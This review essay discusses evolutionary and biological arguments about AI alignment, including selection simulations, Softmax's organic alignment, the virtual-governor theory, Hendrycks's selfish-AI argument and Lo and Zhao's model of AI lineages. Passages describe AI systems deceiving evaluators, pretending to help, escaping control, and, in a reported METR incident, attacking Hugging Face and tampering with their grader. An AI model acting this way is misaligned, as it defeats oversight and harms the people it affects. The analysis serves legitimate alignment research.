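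Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters, one beneficial, one nearly neutral and one deceptive. When the clusters were equally common, the models' average value to the world ended close to zero. Mutation, which replaced some beliefs whenever a model was copied, gave selection more variation to act on. At the strongest setting, the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average value was still slightly negative.

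Eicher tried several remedies:

| Change to the basic simulation | Test score | Value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs | No clear change | Fell by 0.060 | No clear benefit reported |
| Evaluators who gradually improve | Fell by 0.101 | Rose by 0.048 (borderline) | Fell by 4.4 points |
| Both of these, with mutation | No clear change | Rose by 0.122 | Fell by 8.7 points |

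Only the combination reduced deception and raised value without lowering test scores. According to the paper's conclusion, test scores improved too, but the results show no significant change. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary.

The simulation also leaves out the hardest part of the remedy. It improves the evaluators by raising the correlation between signal and value, but real developers would have to find out which reassuring answers come from harmful models. The result supports the narrower conclusion that selecting harder on a flawed test is a poor substitute for using a better one.

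### What toy games and short runs can show

A simple experiment can refute a general claim. The donation game shows that language models don't all evolve cooperation under the same rules, and the token market shows that selection can ruin a trait nobody meant to change. Simple games also let researchers isolate a cause, as Pilgrim and colleagues did by removing selection and keeping everything else the same.

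These experiments are much less useful for predicting what will happen in real deployments. Agents in these games usually have only a few possible moves, and they can't leave, form alliances or change the rules. Short runs can also mislead. An experimenter who stopped the two-group example after three generations would have seen cooperation rise and missed its collapse.

Unlike bacteria, language models also start a game with a great deal of human knowledge. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents had to survive in a simulated world without instructions on how to behave. Attacks made up 9% to 14% of their actions under moderate pressure to survive, and disappeared when every agent survived but had to compete for mates. The paper attributes such behaviour to what the model had learned in training. An agent may therefore cooperate because it recognises a familiar situation,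 before selection has had any effect, and a newer model may respond differently to the same game.

The language-model experiments described here also leave the central question largely untested, because they copied individual agents, prompts or messages rather than whole teams. A direct test would start with many mixed teams and copy the best teams intact in one condition, the best agents from any team in another, and random teams in a third. It would need to run long enough for defectors to appear and spread, and it would also need to measure how the winning teams affected people outside them.

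## Arguments from biology to AI systems

No one has yet run such a test, so the case for aligning AI agents the way evolution aligned cells rests on argument. People who start from the same biology reach nearly opposite conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about what ties a part to its whole.

### Softmax and organic alignment

Softmax claims that alignment between individuals always means sharing fundamental goals. In its view, individuals come to share goals when they belong to a group whose members need one another, as liver cells and muscle cells do. Evolution has aligned living things this way in bodies, packs and societies, so AI agents that learn in groups could also come to share goals, first with one another and eventually with people.

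Softmax contrasts this "organic" alignment with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. Hierarchical alignment fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and the company argues that such failures become more likely as the system gets smarter.

The weak step in the argument is inferring shared goals from mutual need. A tumour cell needs the body's blood supply as much as a liver cell does, yet it can kill the body. Soybeans and their bacteria also need each other, but the plant has to cut off bacteria that stop supplying nitrogen. Besides needing each other, liver and muscle cells descend from the same egg, and their genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm.

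The evidence from nature is also more mixed than Softmax suggests. Adult honeybees determine which larvae become queens by controlling their food, a fairly hierarchical arrangement. An online critic of the company also argued that evolution cannot design anything from the top down, so the rarity of such design in nature does not show that it works badly.

Emmett Shear does not think shared goals are enough either. In an online exchange about the company's plans, he said that cells must generally try to stay aligned and be good at it, but that a body also needs an immune system for when this fails. He compared the failures of organic alignment to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups. The critic replied that such a defence works only if attackers don't have too great an advantage, and that it gives a false sense of security if one rogue agent can do damage faster than the others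 can stop it.

Shear's addition brings his view closer to the biology, where policing usually extended existing cooperation. But an immune system protects its own body, so an equivalent in a group of agents would protect people only if the group treated harm to people as harm to itself.

Softmax also replaces evolution with learning. It plans to train agents in simple game worlds until they align in small groups, then combine those groups into larger agents and repeat this until the agents can align with people. An agent that learns from rewards may cooperate only while cooperation is rewarded, and critics doubt that this method would give agents values that keep them cooperating when it isn't. The final step, aligning the agents with people, has the least support because the agents may depend on one another without depending on people.

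Softmax's *Media* lists five talks and interviews from July 2025 to January 2026, including a technical overview of how the company trains groups of agents. By late 2026, Softmax's home page offered a platform where people and their coding agents build players for multiplayer games and climb the rankings. The company claims that skills such as cooperation and negotiation will carry over to the real world, but the page reports no test of this. The rankings also reward whatever strategy wins, and cooperation is rewarded only in some games.

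### The virtual governor

Michael Levin's account of cancer as a loss of signals is part of a broader argument about alignment. According to the preprint *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor*, the parts of a decentralised system usually don't have information about what the whole needs. They can still meet those needs if signals turn a problem for the whole into a problem for each part. The network of signals then behaves as if it had a goal of its own, and the preprint calls this goal-like structure a virtual governor.

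The name comes from power grids, where generators must together match the demand for electricity although none of them measures the total. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls across the grid, and each generator responds by producing more. For example, if ten generators each add 10 megawatts for every 0.1-hertz fall, a 100-megawatt rise in demand lowers the frequency by 0.1 hertz, and each generator supplies a tenth of the increase.

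If one owner saves fuel by making his generator ignore the frequency, the other nine supply about 11 megawatts each, the frequency settles 0.11 hertz lower, and his lights stay on. The frequency indicates what the grid needs, but a contract, a regulator or an engineer has to make the owner respond. A price provides both the information and a reason to act on it, because a baker who bakes more when the price of bread rises also earns more.

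The preprint says this mechanism is "the only way alignment can occur" in decentralised systems whose parts do not represent the whole's goals. It argues that if the parts did not respond to any signal about the whole's problems, their behaviour would be unrelated to those problems and could not reliably solve them. This argument is convincing for a system that must correct unpredictable disturbances, such as a grid.

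But parts can also serve a whole without correcting anything. An animal's chromosomes do so because each chromosome in a pair has an equal chance of getting into an egg or sperm, and they receive no signal about how the animal is doing. A defender could reply that equal chances change what benefits a chromosome and so count as part of a governor. That would make the claim true by definition, since any arrangement that aligned the parts would count. The preprint's list of governors is already very wide, and includes the centre of gravity of a hollow sphere, whose parts could hardly act against the whole.

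The preprint also compares the governor to the "dictator" in Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem. Arrow proved that, under a few plausible conditions, a voting rule can guarantee a consistent group ranking only by always following one voter. The comparison gives the theory little support, because Arrow's dictator overrides everyone else, while a virtual governor is supposed to combine pressures from many parts.

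The theory is compatible with selection. Signals explain how cells coordinate today, while selection can explain why cells respond to the signals and why bodies have defences against cells that stop responding. The preprint treats participation as optional and cancer as a form of exit.

Signals can also produce results that selection never favoured. When researchers disturbed the electrical signals in pieces of flatworm, some pieces regrew with two heads, and the two-headed worms kept regrowing two heads after later cuts. This change required no breeding, although the cells still relied on an evolved signalling system. Changing the signals can therefore change what a whole does much faster than selection could.

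It also shows that good coordination can serve a bad goal. The preprint includes this caveat for AI, saying that virtual governors will solve the alignment problem "in one sense or another", but that people still need to find out what a governor's values will be and where they come from.

*From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026), another preprint, treats misalignment as an externality, which it defines as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its "cognitive light cone". This cone is the size of the largest goal the agent can actively pursue. In this view, cancer cells have shrunk their goals from building a body to looking after themselves, and alignment requires agents to enlarge their goals together.

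Larger goals are not necessarily kinder, however. A chess engine that calculates further ahead than its opponent uses those calculations to beat him. The definition also fits some ordinary externalities badly. People downstream of a dye works may campaign for clean water for years, so the pollution is well within the goals they pursue, but they still suffer from it.

Lyons and colleagues suggest that markets could help people and AI systems align with each other. In one of their examples, Alice's parties are worth $10 to her and cost Bob $20 in lost sleep, so he pays her $15 to stop. Both are $5 better off than if the parties had continued. If Alice had needed Bob's permission, there would have been no parties and he would have kept his $15. Bargaining with AI systems would likewise protect people only as far as they had enforceable rights or something to pay with.

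### Wholes that shape what their parts experience

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) explain how a whole can align its parts without waiting for selection to replace them. By controlling what its parts experience, it can change their behaviour within a single lifetime. A developing mammal, for example, makes more cells than it needs and keeps those that form the right connections.

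A whole that controls its parts' information can solve a problem that the parts cannot solve individually. Suppose ten agents would each gain from a new way of working, but only if they all adopted it. Any agent that switched alone would lose, so none will switch first. The whole can offer all ten the same choice at once, between everyone switching and nobody switching, and each will then prefer to switch. Selection among wholes could favour those that arrange such choices.

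Developers can do this more thoroughly than any animal's body can, because they write an agent's instructions and can decide which messages reach it and what it remembers. This is a good reason to expect internal alignment to be easier to engineer in AI systems than it was to evolve in animals.

But control of this kind works best on simple parts. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that parts repeatedly became simpler during transitions in individuality. Cells lost the ability to live alone, and social insects with specialised castes evolved smaller brains. Clever parts may be more useful, but they are harder to control, and bodies and colonies already spend resources policing the simpler parts they have.

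This counts against Softmax's claim that smarter agents become better at aligning themselves. Human societies are a partial exception, since they get clever people to cooperate through reputation, punishment and pay. But they have not become superorganisms, and people still move freely between groups. A developer who wants a team of highly capable agents is therefore better off studying societies than bodies, although societies are much less completely aligned.

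### Hendrycks on selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He argues that AI systems show variation, inheritance and differences in success, so natural selection will act on them. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which helps an agent spread at the expense of others whether or not it intends harm. He also argues that the usual exceptions, such as altruism towards kin, will not extend to people.

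The first premise is sound but establishes little. Muir's hens met the same three conditions, and the outcome depended on who chose the parents. Hendrycks's own example of web browsers also suggests that the outcome depends on who chooses. When Internet Explorer became slow and insecure, Chrome replaced it. Selection favoured the browser that served people better because the users choosing between them could tell which one did.

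Hendrycks expects competition to weaken such choices. An AI system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so a firm that uses the second kind may do better. Firms may also remove human checks that slow them down. He lists both being useful and only appearing useful among the traits that help an AI system spread. Which trait spreads more depends on whether users can tell the two apart, and results from the models trained to win over simulated audiences suggest that they often can't. The premise about selfishness is therefore strongest where users can't check what they are getting, or where the harm falls on somebody else.

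Hendrycks reverses Hamilton's rule of kin selection, saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. People carry no copies of an AI system's code, so their relatedness to it is zero for this purpose. Even under the correct rule, therefore, kinship can't justify any cost to an AI system of helping people.

His argument about group selection bears most directly on the inference from cells to AI. Like Wilson, he expects selection between groups to make members kind to one another and often vicious to outsiders. Groups of AI systems that included people would win only if the people added something, so selection on whole groups would favour groups that left people out.

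This follows if people contribute nothing, and Chassang's model of AI farms reaches a similar result. Hendrycks also expects AI systems to see one another as members of the same group, which is less convincing. Many of today's competing groups are firms, which contain both people and AI systems. If a firm's systems spread when the firm does well, selection would set them against the systems of rival firms. Likewise, a dog's cells don't cooperate with the cells of other dogs merely because they are all cells. Such selection would protect employees only while firms needed them, and it would not protect people outside the firm.

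The attack that METR reported in August 2026 supports part of the argument, although it was not a selection experiment. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in the attack, an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

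### When helping people pays

Hendrycks accepts that AI systems may return favours, but only while people have something to offer. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a November 2026 draft by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, works out what selection would favour during that period.

In the model, a lineage is a family of AI systems that share an inherited tendency to help people. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), every instance either helps people or works only on its own replication. Helping reduces an instance's number of copies by a fraction c. With probability p, a fault in shared software or hardware strikes the whole lineage at once, and its instances then need restoring. People restore each instance with probability s if it helped and 1 − s if it did not.

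A lineage's long-run size is the product of its growth in every generation, so one near-total loss can cancel many good generations. Helping works like insurance against that loss. Lo and Zhao prove that, when s is above one-half, selection favours lineages in which the share of helpful actions is

p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

Here a is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. A negative result means never helping, and a result above 1 means always helping.

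Suppose a shared failure comes once in 20 generations on average, helping reduces copies by 10%, and people restore only the instances that helped. If the lineage can't restore itself, the formula gives a helping rate of 0.05/0.10, or 50%. A lineage that never helps disappears at the first failure. One that helps half the time loses half its instances in a failure, while one that always helps loses none (if each restored instance leaves one copy). But the lineage that helps half the time grows 5.6% faster in every normal generation, so over 20 generations with one failure, it ends up 40% larger than the one that always helps.

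Alignment can therefore survive even though it is costly, provided that people's help goes mainly to the systems that earn it. When some of the help leaks to the others, the insurance loses value:

| Share of restoration decisions that people get right (s) | Lineage can't restore itself | Self-restoration at 10% of people's capacity | Self-restoration at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% helpful | 41% | 31% |
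| 90% | 38% | 26% | 14% |
| 80% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, selection favours no helping at all below an accuracy of about 74%, even if the lineage depends completely on people. Growth in the number of AI systems can have a similar effect. If people have a fixed amount of help to give and the AI population doubles, each instance gets half as much. A lineage at 90% accuracy would then move from the third column to the fourth, even if its own technology had not improved.

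People can also reward helpful systems in normal times. If the reward is a fraction B of an instance's usual output, selection favours helping all the time when (2s − 1) × B is at least c, where s is the accuracy of rewards and c is the fraction of output an instance loses by helping. At 80% accuracy and a 10% loss, a reward of 17% is enough, however rare failures are. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of rewards in a role like that of relatedness. Rewards are the best answer to Hendrycks's point about kinship, because people don't need to be related to AI systems if they can direct rewards well.

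How reassuring this is depends on who does the rewarding. The company that owns a system will often decide whether to restore it, and companies will tend to restore the systems that make money. The accuracy s then depends on how well profit tracks benefit to people. Checking which systems help people also takes effort, and everyone gains from the result, so people have a reason to leave the checking to others.

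Even if some AI actions help people, that may not be enough. Suppose that a self-directed action harms people as much as a helpful one benefits them, that AI's influence keeps growing without limit, and that AI systems can outgrow the human population without human help. People then decline in the model unless more than half of all actions are helpful. In the example, the helpful share never exceeds 50%, and it reaches 50% only if lineages have no capacity to restore themselves.

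Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of assumed values, with no self-restoration and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough helping in 2.4% of them, and adding a reward of 20% raised this to 36%. These results suggest that rewards in normal times matter a great deal, but they are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the inputs.

### How AI systems differ from cells

Exact copying mostly helps internal alignment. A body's cells accumulate mutations as they divide, while a developer can copy an agent a million times without changing it. A team made from one agent therefore starts with no variation for within-group selection to act on, and the developer can go back to a tested version. The copies may still diverge if they get different instructions, memories or training, and they will all share any hidden flaw in the original.

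Agents that run the same model share its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, much as the cells of a body share genes. But shared genes align cells only because the cells depend on the body to pass those genes on. A copy of a model has no comparable reason to help another copy unless its training or instructions give it one.

Shared weights may also make copies act alike, which can help or hurt people. Lo and Zhao's main model lets each copy act independently, so a lineage can help part of the time. If all the copies act alike, selection favours either always helping or never helping. In the example above, without self-restoration, it favours always helping if accuracy exceeds about 88%, and never helping if accuracy is lower. Acting alike therefore raises the helpful share from 38% to 100% at 90% accuracy, but lowers it from 18% to zero at 80%.

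Designers can choose what to select, which is the greatest advantage for aligning AI systems with people. Nobody chose the criteria by which bodies succeeded, but a developer can score a team on what it does to outsiders and refuse to copy it if it harms them. But if the developer's checks are imperfect, harsher penalties can make matters worse. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping people reduces an AI system's copies by 10%, pretending to help reduces them by 15%, escaping control reduces them by 20%, and evaluators misjudge 10% of the systems they check. Evaluators penalise any system they judge unhelpful by blocking a share of its copies. Honest helping leaves a system with the most copies only if that share is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems that ignore people are copied most. Above it, honest systems lose so many copies to mistaken penalties that systems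 that pretend to help are copied more.

Fast change helps while developers remain in control, because they can correct in weeks a fault that evolution might need thousands of years to remove. Once they are no longer in control, the same speed becomes harmful. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. If helpful systems leave 5% fewer copies per generation than self-directed ones, and nobody rewards helping, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems will fall to about 8% of its starting value after 50 generations. Laws and institutions would have little time to respond.

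The biggest weakness in arguments from biology to AI systems is that AI systems don't share a common reproductive fate with people. A liver cell dies with its body, but an AI system can keep running and spreading after the person it served has died, much as a contagious cancer can outlive its first host by spreading to others.

Dependence on people can partly replace a common fate. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI lineages that can't restore themselves never drive the human population to zero, because as the number of people falls, they can restore fewer systems, and failures then shrink the AI population. But selection may favour lineages that escape this dependence. In the example, at 80% accuracy, each unit of output that a lineage uses to help people brings it six units of restoration after a failure. If using the same unit for its own recovery brought seven, selection would favour lineages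 that stopped helping people altogether.
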